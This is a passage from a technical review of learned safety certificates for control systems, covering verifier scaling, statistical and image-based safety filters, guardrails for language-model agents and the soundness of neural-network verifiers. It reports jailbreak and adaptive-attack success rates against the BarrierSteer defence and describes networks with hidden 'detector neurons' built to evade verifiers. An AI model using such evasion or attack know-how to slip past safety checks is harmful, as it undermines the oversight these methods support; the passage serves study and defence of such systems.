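|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators linked like a large power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Oscillators, each linked to all others | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Interacting populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
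| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

No other neural certificate described so far covers a system of comparable size, and the corner checks are a valid proof if the assumptions hold. However, the 13,659-state system takes only its pattern of connections from a power grid test case, and each node is a single oscillator with its own control input, so it is not a detailed model of a grid.

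Every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the state dimension. Of these samples, n are the lowest corners of the unsafe boxes, one for each variable that could exceed its limit. The program evaluates only the network at these corners. The other 3K + 1 samples can involve the simulator, and there are seven of them for the 13,659 oscillators. This agrees with the paper's proof, which bounds the number of simulator queries independently of n for a fixed K.

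On the Lotka–Volterra system, the paper compares its monotone method with Fossil 2.0 and with an earlier method that relies on Lipschitz bounds. With two populations, Fossil took 47.5 seconds, the Lipschitz method 85.9 and the monotone method 5.2. With three populations, the monotone method took 6.2 seconds, while neither of the others finished within 12 hours. With a hundred populations, the monotone method took 10.1 seconds. The comparison shows how much monotonicity helps on this system, since the other two methods don't use it. It isn't a general measure of Fossil, which certified the nine-dimensional system of Kranzlmüller and colleagues in 1.6 seconds.

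### What the large cases have in common

At least two of the large systems are easy to prove safe by hand. In the traffic model, the inflow is at most 7.5, all densities start at or below 5, and the limit is 40. If every density is 10, each segment can send out cars at a rate of 15(1 − e^(−0.7)), or about 7.55, so the first density falls slightly at the next step and the others stay at 10. Densities that start at or below 10 therefore stay at or below 10. This proof takes one evaluation of the model, while the proof using the network took 151,001 samples. Even if the simulator were a black box, trying round numbers would soon find a density that works.

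The oscillators start with phases between 0 and π/16, and the unsafe set begins at π/8. Each oscillator pulls its neighbours towards its own phase, so even with no control input the highest phase never rises and the system stays safe.

For a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set, if any sequence of inputs keeps the system safe, applying the smallest input at every step does too, because the smallest input always gives the lowest next state. The braking car is monotone if the state is its speed and its closeness to the wall, and the input is throttle. Its smallest input is full braking. The method also requires a controller whose output never falls as the state grows, so the car cannot brake harder as it approaches the wall. Constant full braking satisfies this rule, but most useful braking controllers do not. The rule does not apply when the input is a disturbance. The traffic proof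 holds for every inflow from 0 to 7.5, so it also covers any learned controller that sets the inflow within those limits.

Some tasks fail the condition on the unsafe set. A drone meant to hold a fixed height can be too high or too low, and the states where it is too low are not upper-closed. If the whole system is fixed and monotone, an engineer can prove the upper and lower limits separately, reversing the order for the lower one. If a controller still has to be found, it must respect both limits, and the smallest input is no longer always the safest.

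The claim of linear growth also relies on Alavi and colleagues' assumption that the number of boxes stays the same as the dimension grows. The unsafe set in their examples needs n boxes. This breaks the assumption but does little harm, because the count still grows linearly. The rest of the state space is harder to cover, because cutting each of 1,000 variables into just two intervals would give 2^1000 boxes. The reported sample counts are only large enough for one box over the whole safe region, and looking far enough ahead makes up for this coarse cover. The ribosome model needed a lookahead of K = 2,500 with 500 sites and K = 5,000 with 1,000, and the running time rose from about an hour to nearly four.

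The method needs no equations, but it treats the simulator's output as exact. A larger K therefore requires the simulator to be accurate over a longer run, which in the traffic proof is 50,000 steps. Monotonicity has to be established from knowledge of the physics, because no finite number of queries can show that an unknown system is monotone. A single region where a larger state leads to a smaller successor can invalidate the corner checks without affecting the loss.

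Finally, the training loss may never reach zero. The theorem guarantees that a safe system has a monotone certificate, but not that gradient descent will find it or that the chosen boxes are fine enough to confirm it. The algorithm can stop with a failure, which does not show whether the system is safe.

### Embedding other systems

Alavi and colleagues answer the objection that most systems are not monotone by saying that studying monotone ones "entails limited loss of generality". Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual construction replaces each state variable with an upper and a lower limit. It computes a variable's next upper limit from the upper limits of the variables that push that variable up and the lower limits of those that push it down. Raising any upper limit or lowering any lower limit can then only widen the next limits, so the larger system is monotone.

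The cost is that the limits forget how the variables are related. Consider the system

x₁⁺ = 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂,

which spirals inwards. Its distance from the origin shrinks by about 15% at every step. If both variables start between −1 and 1, neither ever exceeds √2, or about 1.41, so a limit of 1.5 is safe. In the embedded system, the upper limit of x₁ after one step is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which combines the highest x₁ with the lowest x₂. The same happens to the other limits, so they all grow by 20% per step and pass 1.5 at the third. The embedded system is therefore unsafe although the real one is safe. By the paper's own theorem, no monotone certificate exists for it, and neither finer boxes nor a larger K would help.

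The loss may be small for some systems, but the paper doesn't measure it because all its benchmarks are already monotone. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) are more cautious in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*. They write that existing monotonicity-based methods do not apply when an interconnected system as a whole is not monotone, and scale poorly to large systems even when it is.

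Their alternative is to divide the system into monotone parts, prove a certificate for each part and combine the certificates with a matrix inequality. The division always works if the sign of each variable's influence on each other variable is the same everywhere, as it is in the spiral. Each of the n variables becomes a separate part that takes all n variables as inputs, so there are n² inputs, or a million for a system with 1,000 variables.

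## Learned barriers without a full proof

Verifiers rarely handle more than about ten state dimensions, except in special classes such as monotone systems. A robot that works from camera images has thousands, and nobody has written down equations for how its images change. Engineers still train barriers for such systems, but they have to replace the proof with a weaker claim.

### Estimating the worst violation

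A Lyapunov proof needs V′ to be negative at every state in a region, so it is enough to know the maximum of V′ there. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates that maximum statistically. The region excludes a small level set around the target, which a separate local argument has to cover.

1. Start many searches at random states in the region. At each step, a search moves in the direction that raises V′, adds a small random push, and returns to the region if it has left.
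2. Divide the final values of V′ into blocks and keep the largest value in each block.
3. Fit a *generalised extreme value distribution* to these maxima. This family of curves describes the largest of many independent draws, and has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at μ − σ/ξ, which is the estimate of the true maximum.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled maxima to get an upper confidence limit for that endpoint. Accept V if the limit is below zero and the curve fits the data.

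For example, with μ = −0.5, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.5, the endpoint is −0.3. If ξ is −0.1 instead, the endpoint is +0.5, so the method rejects V even if every search ended at a negative value.

Under a ten-minute limit, SCORE accepted a certificate for a system with 500 state dimensions. Sum-of-squares programming reached 20 dimensions, neural Lyapunov functions checked by an SMT solver reached 10, and two other neural designs with SMT checks reached 2. However, the 500-dimensional system is linear, and the candidate certificate is a quadratic form in a fixed library of functions, with no neural network. The test shows that SCORE can run in 500 dimensions, but engineers can already find an exact quadratic Lyapunov function for a stable linear system of this size in seconds by solving a set of linear equations.

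On the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming proved a region covering 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE accepted 83% with the same polynomial and 37% with its own simpler candidate.

In place of a proof, Zanotta and colleagues claim that V′ is negative throughout the region at a stated confidence level, 99.99% in the large example, provided that several assumptions hold. The searches must have run long enough to settle into their long-run distribution, the blocks must be large, and the maximum of V′ must be an isolated peak rather than a plateau. They acknowledge that finite runs cannot in general establish that the searches have settled, and call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". If V′ has a narrow peak that no search finds, the peak does not affect the block maxima, and the curve may still fit them perfectly.

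High dimension also makes the extrapolation fragile, because a tiny error in the fitted shape parameter ξ can hide a violation. By the paper's theorem, an ordinary rounded peak in n dimensions gives ξ = −2/n. In two dimensions, the endpoint is one σ above μ. In 500 dimensions, ξ is −0.004 and the endpoint is 250σ above μ, but an estimate of −0.02 would put it only 50σ above.

### Learned reachability

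Hamilton–Jacobi methods compute a *value function*, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. States with a value at or above zero are safe, so the value function can serve as B. If the margin is the braking car's distance from the wall, the safest action is full braking and the value is d − v²/(2a), the same B as before.

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach (2021) trains a neural network with sine activations to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states, instead of solving for this function on a grid. The network also takes a time as input, and a positive value should mean that the system can stay safe for that long. Because training leaves errors, some states with a positive value may be unsafe.

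In 2023, Lin and Bansal proposed a *scenario* check for such networks. It samples random states from the set that the network classifies as safe and tests whether the learned controller keeps the system safe when started from each one. If the controller fails from a fraction ε of the set, N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.00069, this is about 0.001, so 10,000 samples without a failure give 99.9% confidence that the failing fraction is below about 0.07%. The bound does not depend on the state dimension, and the test does not require access to the network's internals.

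The original check gives no assurance if even one sample fails. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows some failures in exchange for a weaker guarantee. With five failures in 10,000 samples, the standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.16% on the failure probability, at the same confidence.

These methods still need a model to simulate. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns the model from data and widens the model's predictions by *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width. The paper claims, at a chosen confidence level, that the system is likely to stay safe over a fixed number of steps.

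### How a controller can reach the violating fraction

The 0.07% is a share of volume, and in many dimensions a region with a small share of the volume can still span much of each variable's range. A six-dimensional box shrunk evenly to 0.07% of its volume still spans about 30% of the original range of every variable. In twelve dimensions, it spans about 55%.

The check also assumes a random starting state. In a safety filter, however, the learned safe controller takes over from whatever state the core has reached, which is not random. A core trained to reach a goal quickly will tend to pass close to obstacles at high speed, where errors in B matter most. If B wrongly allows a shortcut, reinforcement learning will reward the core for taking it, and may bring it back to the same bad states on every run. A crash rate of 100% is therefore possible even with a violating fraction of 0.07%.

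The probabilities from reach-avoid supermartingales did not have this weakness because they covered every starting state and averaged only over the modelled noise. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that a set produced by a conformal method can contain a future sample with the required probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states.

### Safety filters that work from images

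Some failures are hard to define even though they are easy to see. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. No camera shows where the Skittles are inside the bag, and a formula for how a soft bag deforms would be extremely difficult to write.

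Their filter uses a *world model*, a network trained on recordings of the robot to predict what happens next. An encoder compresses each camera image, along with readings from the robot's joints, into a list of numbers z called the *latent state*, and a second network predicts the next z for a given action. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be positive on safe images and negative on failed ones. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates a function B with

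B(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of B(next z) }.

B is negative if failure has already happened or if every action leads to it. At each step the filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If B at that state is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a learned safety controller takes over. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold by hand at 0.3 on the real robot.

In a simulation where the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, B turned negative at step 14, when the blocks started to tip, while the classifier recognised a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter raised the safe success rate from 64% to 80% and cut the toppling rate from 36% to 20%.

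On the real robot, a controller trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but not with M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and the world model had been trained on only 1,300 recordings, all with Skittles.

The evidence for safety here is experimental. The closest thing to a formal check was a test on a simulated car with three state dimensions, for which a grid method could compute the true safe set. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, and its safety controller succeeded from 240 of the 250 starting states where success was possible. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances" because errors in the world model, the classifier and B can combine.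 A successor, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running, so the filter depends on one more learned judgement.

### Information that the encoder discards

Even a perfect barrier on the latent state can fail if the encoder drops something that matters for safety. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) give an example with a cart that balances a pole on a track. The latent state contains the pole's angle and rotation but not the cart's position. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied but not on where the cart is, so a latent model can predict the latent state without error. In two simulated runs with identical latent states throughout, the cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other. No monitor that receives only the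 latent state and the inputs can detect that the cart has left the track.

The loss does less harm if the hidden part of the state settles down by itself. Let h be the true safety margin and φ the latent barrier. For each latent state, let D be the most by which h can vary among the reachable states that share it. Their theorem then guarantees, for a suitably calibrated barrier,

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D),

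with D at its worst value. Here γ bounds the world model's error in predicting how the latent state moves, L bounds the steepness of φ, and α is the rate in the CBF inequality. An engineer can turn this into a proof of safety by building the margin into φ and verifying the inequality again. In one example the barrier always reads 0.5, but the hidden variable can lower h by 0.4, so the true margin may be only 0.1.

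They then trained 60 small encoders for the cart. Half had an extra loss term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. For 29 of those 30, the estimated margins left some region where the theorem could guarantee safety. Of the other 30, one let the cart leave the track, and none of the remaining 29 had such a region. The world model's error did not indicate which encoders were better, and was on average larger for the better ones. The margins are estimated from samples, so they prove nothing about the encoders. The training also used the true state, which an image-based robot doesn't have.

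### A calibrated threshold

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) replaces a hand-set threshold with a conformal one. A network gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. To accept at most 5% of unsafe actions, an engineer can collect the scores of 199 unsafe actions not used in training and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

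This argument requires the new action to be *exchangeable* with the 199, meaning that every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely. Retraining the core can violate this assumption, because the new core may propose different unsafe actions. The bound is an average over possible calibration sets, and it applies to one action at a time. If a core proposes 20 unsafe actions and the errors are independent, at least one gets through with probability 64%. Refusing an action helps only if the backup controller that takes over is safe.

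A poor network meets the same 5% bound by refusing more safe actions. To measure how many of these refusals the encoder causes, the paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell holds 30 safe cases and two unsafe ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 30 safe cases to stop the two unsafe ones. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels left a smaller share of safe cases in such mixed cells than either adding a classifier to an existing world model or training the world model on the labels too. At the same conformal level, the filter with the separate encoder also refused the fewest safe actions in a visual navigation task.

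### Guardrails for language-model agents

A *guardrail* for a language model usually blocks text that looks harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking is not always safe when the model acts in the world. For example, a model that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle may cause a crash.

The guardrail ReGuard applies the value function above to an agent that reads and writes text. It is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in a simulator to predict whether a proposed action will lead to a later failure and, if so, to supply a safer action. The simulator measures failure by outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget, rather than by the wording of the text. The same guardrail can supervise different language models without access to their weights.

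In simulated driving from text descriptions, ReGuard's own actions reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison guardrail that knew the car's true position failed in 13.2%. ReGuard's monitor is weaker than its controller, recognising only 56% of the proposed actions from which ReGuard could not recover. In a shopping task with a 50-dollar budget, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

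In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The prompt already contained the correct action, so the result measures persuasion more than judgement. All of this evidence comes from simulation, without a proof about the trained monitor, and Pandya and colleagues say that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many agent tasks.

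### Barriers on a language model's hidden states

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier to a language model's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers the model computes as it generates each token (a word or part of a word). The method trains several networks to output positive values on hidden states from harmless responses and negative values on those from harmful ones, then combines the networks into one barrier B. When B is too low, it uses a formula like the one in a safety filter to shift the hidden state by the smallest amount that satisfies the CBF inequality.

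Tran and colleagues prove that the shifted state satisfies the inequality under local dynamics in which the controller can move the hidden state in any direction at any speed. With that much freedom, any smooth B meets the CBF condition wherever its gradient is nonzero. The theorem therefore doesn't address whether a positive B means harmless text, and they state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier being correct. The inequality is also weak at α = 0.01, the setting used for the main results, because a state with negative B has to recover only 1% of the shortfall per token.

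The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced harmful text. The first pair of columns covers new harmful requests, made with nine attack methods that also supplied the training data. The second pair covers an attack that adapts to the defence and was not used in training.

| Model | Known attacks, no defence | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
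| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

The adaptive attack is the better test of a barrier, because an attacker looks for the states where B is wrong. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α to 1 cut the attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal. Even at the mild setting, the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, despite the paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves usefulness.

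### Obstacles to a proof

A faster verifier would not be enough for these systems. A world model is a network with known weights, so a verifier could in principle bound its predictions like those of any other network. But the resulting theorem would apply to the bag as the world model predicts it, which can be far from the real bag, as the M&M's show. An agent's surroundings may also include websites and people, for which there is no trusted equation.

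A barrier proof also has to show that B is negative on every unsafe state, which requires a definition of "unsafe" that a verifier can use. Shopping budgets and collisions can be defined this way, as long as the verifier knows the true state. For spilled sweets and harmful text, there are only examples labelled by people or other networks, and a proof based on a classifier learned from those examples would carry over the classifier's mistakes.

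The size of the state is another obstacle. The latent state has 544 numbers in the smaller of the two world models that Nakamura and colleagues describe, and 98,304 in the one for the real robot. ReGuard's text input in the driving task has 378,880. The lidar quadrotor needed 2.7 billion boxes, but halving each of 544 variables just once gives about 10¹⁶⁴. Most of these boxes correspond to no image a camera could produce, and B may well fail there without endangering the robot. Excluding them would require a description of all realistic images, which nobody has either.

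## What a verified certificate takes for granted

A proof covers only the formulas the engineer gave the verifier. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the verifier works on a *computation graph*, a sequence of arithmetic steps that combines the model, the controller and the certificate. A physical machine can differ from that graph in its dynamics, sensors, timing and arithmetic, and the verifier can also be wrong.

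### Errors in the model

In the braking example with a = 5, a car at 10 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall has B = 0 and counts as safe. If the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

An engineer can allow for this as Wei and colleagues do in the Lyapunov condition, by assuming the worst error within a known limit. If the true dynamics differ from the model by at most δ(x), the CBF inequality becomes

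max over u in U of [ ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ] − ‖∇B(x)‖δ(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The new term is the most by which the error can lower B′, and a verifier can bound it like the others.

For the car, suppose that the braking may fall short by up to 1 metre per second squared. This error affects only the speed, so it lowers B′ by at most v/5. At the edge of the old safe set, full braking then gives B′ = −v/5, and the inequality fails for any moving car. Raising the threshold on B does not restore invariance, because B falls by 0.2 metres for every metre travelled, even under full braking. The engineer needs a different function,

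B = d − v²/(2(a − δ)) = d − v²/8.

Full braking now keeps B′ at or above zero for every error up to 1. The certified set is smaller because the car needs 12.5 metres instead of 10 at 10 metres per second, and 112.5 instead of 90 at 30. As δ approaches 5, the required distance grows without limit. A neural B has no explicit braking constant to change, so the engineer has to retrain the network with the extra term and verify it again.

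Dawson and colleagues describe how Choi, Castañeda and others learned the missing terms of the inequality from data instead of assuming a limit on them. This let a simulated two-legged walker with 14 state dimensions adapt when the mass and inertia of its limbs changed. But a proof would still need a limit on the error in the learned terms.

Sometimes the model in the proof is itself a trained network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes a benchmark that requires a stability proof for a planar quadrotor. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which lets verifiers that cannot handle sines and cosines attempt the task. A "verified" answer then applies to the approximation, and the benchmark's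 description does not bound its error relative to the original equations.

Because the network and the equations are both formulas, a verifier could compute δ by bounding their difference on each small box, much as Vertovec and colleagues bound the error of a first-order approximation. The proof would then hold for the equations, but the engineer would still need flight data to extend it to a real quadrotor.

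### Errors in the measured state

A safety filter evaluates B at the state the sensors report. Suppose the car's distance and speed readings may be off by 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. At readings of 12 metres and 10 metres per second, with α(B) = B, the filter requires braking of at least 4 metres per second squared. The true state could be as bad as 11.5 metres and 10.5 metres per second, which requires about 4.8. A filter that does not account for the possible error may therefore brake too gently.

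The remedy is to require the inequality at every state that fits the readings. Dawson and colleagues describe a general version by Dean and colleagues, which uses limits on how steep B and its rate of change can be. If the left side of the inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance in the state space, and the estimated state is within ε of the true state, then the inequality holds at the true state whenever the left side is at least Lε at the estimate. In 2022 Dawson and colleagues knew of no published work on learning barrier functions that meet this stricter condition, and they expected such functions to be harder to find.

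The proof for the lidar quadrotor covers the estimator's starting error, but not noise in the readings.

### The time between updates

A continuous-time proof assumes that the filter can change the input at every instant, but a real computer holds each input for a fraction of a second before updating it.

The car example shows how a delay between updates can cause a crash. When the car stands still, v = 0 and B′ = −v + (v/a)u is zero for every input, so the CBF inequality permits full throttle at any distance from the wall. In continuous time this is harmless, because the filter intervenes as soon as the car picks up speed. But if full throttle accelerates the car at 3 metres per second squared and the computer updates every half second, the car moves 0.375 metres and reaches 1.5 metres per second before the next update. It then needs another 0.225 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid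 a crash if it started less than 0.6 metres from the wall. With updates every tenth of a second, that distance shrinks to 2.4 centimetres.

The left side of the inequality stays at or above zero between updates if it is at least MT at each update, where T is the time between updates and M is the most the left side can change per second while the input stays fixed. The alternative is a discrete-time proof, like the ones for the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. Such a proof covers only the moments of the updates and assumes that each update arrives on schedule.

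The car also covers distance during the delay before its brakes respond. The table gives, for a speed reading of 10 metres per second, the smallest distance reading at which the car is still guaranteed to stop in time.

| Departure from the ideal car | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Brakes respond after 0.1 s | 11.0 |
| Readings off by up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s | 11.5 |
| Braking of only 4 m/s² | 12.5 |
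| All three | 15.3 |

Dawson and colleagues report that certificate-based controllers can run at least ten times as often as robust model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at each update. They also list communication delay as a problem that nobody had yet studied for learned certificates.

### Rounding in the verifier

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of digits. A verifier that ignores this rounding can report a bound slightly above zero when the true bound is slightly below zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such errors and found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a verifier meant to decide every case. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

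In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors in the optimisation solvers inside some verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifier configurations on this network in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The three that gave wrong answers all used some form of optimisation. The five that passed included the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, one of the methods alpha-beta-CROWN is built on.

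The standard remedy is *sound rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact value. Not all verifiers use it. Of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, only PyRAT comes with an explicit claim of floating-point soundness, which its developers make for ordinary processors but not for graphics cards.

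### Rounding on the deployed computer

Sound rounding keeps a proof valid for the network as a mathematical function, but the machine runs a rounded version of that function, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Libraries and graphics cards order the additions for speed, and the order may vary from run to run.

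Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier with sound rounding can miss results that a different order of operations would produce. To show that this matters, they hid *detector neurons* in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each detector computes a sum like the one above and switches the network to wrong answers when the result reveals a particular precision or order. On a graphics card, one such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

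They then tested ten verifier configurations on five kinds of network, including the one from 2021. All ten missed the precision-dependent backdoor and the hardest of the three order-dependent ones. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, and four caught the middle one. The hardest never activated in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it, since nobody can easily list every order that a complex system might use.

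In effect, an attacker designed these networks to turn a rounding error into a large change in output. In a certificate trained without that aim, rounding probably matters far less than weak brakes or a poor sensor. It can still matter when the margin is tiny, as in the docking certificates of Mandal and colleagues, which only have to fall by 10⁻⁷ per step. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a flight computer using this format could not reliably detect the smallest permitted decrease. Requiring a larger decrease would remove the problem, if training could achieve it.

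Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the general problem. They expect that a practical solution would fix the precision, rounding rules and order of operations on the deployed machine, and that the verifier would follow the same order. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, for which engineers can bound the rounding error in advance.

### Wrong "verified" answers

Verifiers are large programs with ordinary bugs. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch false proofs. They trained 26 small classifiers to give the wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer around them, and kept only the points that strong gradient searches could not find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that reports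 "verified" for one of these cases has a bug.

They found bugs in three well-known verifiers.

- Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for two of the four networks with average-pooling layers, which replace blocks of numbers with their averages. With one of its two splitting strategies, alpha-beta-CROWN "verified" all ten planted cases in those two networks.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "verified" 19 of 20 planted cases in two small vision transformers, and all ten in one network with tanh neurons.

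The first two tools shared a library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring pooling blocks never overlap. Both verifiers ran the same faulty code and so agreed on a false result. The developers have since corrected it. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an outside solver, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs in these tests, though it no longer supported the transformers.

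Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs for plain fully connected ReLU networks, the kind used in many neural certificates. This is reassuring for the docking certificates, which Mandal and colleagues checked with Marabou. But Zhou and colleagues tested only classifiers, without dynamics, and did not test the gradient bounds that a CBF proof needs.

The yearly competition discourages such errors by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Its benchmarks now include neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state dimensions, each combined with its dynamics and controller into a single network. For 2026, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, because these had allowed two contradictory answers to count as correct. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance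 of 10⁻⁴ on the output still earns points but cannot refute another tool's proof. This tolerance is a thousand times the smallest decrease in the docking certificates, so the contest would be poorly suited to judging them.

SoundnessBench is also one of the contest's benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every instance in that year's version had a counterexample. Developers who know this can pass by never answering "verified". Zhou and colleagues had originally mixed in ordinary cases to prevent this.

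Some "verified" results in the contest are not claimed to be proofs. SobolBox returns "verified" when its samples and searches find no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

### Proofs that a second program can check

A *proof-producing verifier* outputs a proof that a separate, much smaller program can check. For the function 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) between −1 and 1, the proof could consist of two upper bounds, (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The checker confirms that each line is at or above its ReLU at both ends of the interval, which is enough because a ReLU never bends downwards. It then substitutes the lines into the function and gets a lower bound of 0.2. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors, and a bug in the program that found the lines cannot invalidate a bound that the checker correctly accepts.

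When a verifier splits on neurons, it has to show that certain sets of linear inequalities have no solution. A proof can list which inequalities to add to reach a contradiction. For example, if x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. Checking the proof only requires doing the addition, even if finding the right combination took a long search.

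Proofs can become very large. The final check of the lidar quadrotor visited 2.7 billion boxes. At 100 bytes per box, a full record would take 270 gigabytes, although a checker could recompute some steps instead of reading them. The checker would also have to confirm that the boxes cover the whole region and that the formulas in the proof match the intended dynamics and certificate.

Isac and colleagues presented a proof-producing verifier in 2022, but Zhou and colleagues object that the method is tied to one verifier and cannot check most others. Producing proofs was not yet standard practice in 2026. The competition requires a counterexample for a "violated" answer but no proof for a "verified" one, and none of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions producing proofs. In Li and colleagues' tutorial for control engineers, the example script for a Lyapunov certificate prints a one-word status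 and does not request a proof.

A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build vibecheck, the verifier that took second place in 2026, in two months. Independent checking would be especially useful for software made this way, because a person can review a short checker line by line more easily than a large verifier.

### Trials on real machines

Dawson and colleagues tested a learned barrier function on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. The robot used lidar to avoid obstacles and a beacon to find its goal. They trained its barrier and Lyapunov functions in a single simulated environment, then ran the robot in a room it had not seen. When someone threw a new obstacle in front of it partway through, the robot steered around it. They report no formal verification of the two trained networks. Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm, which lifted bags of sweets,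 also relied on a barrier without a proof. These trials show that learned barriers can work on hardware, but they did not test a verified barrier.

The evidence for the verified quadrotor and docking certificates comes from mathematical models and simulation. A correct proof will always hold in a simulation that uses the same equations, so the simulation does little to test the proof's assumptions. An engineer could test them directly on a real machine by recording the state and commanded input, then comparing the measured change in B with the change the model predicts. If the difference ever exceeds the allowance for model error, the proof does not apply to that machine.

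A runtime monitor can make the same comparison during normal operation. Dawson and colleagues recommend monitors for unverified certificates, but they are just as useful for a verified certificate whose model may be wrong. When the car at 10 metres per second commands full braking and decelerates at only 4 metres per second squared, B falls at 2 metres per second instead of staying level. This warning comes too late if the car first brakes at 10 metres, but if it brakes briefly at 20 metres, it has about 7.5 metres in which to detect the weak brakes and still stop in time.

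## Whether a verified learned envelope is still separate from the learned core

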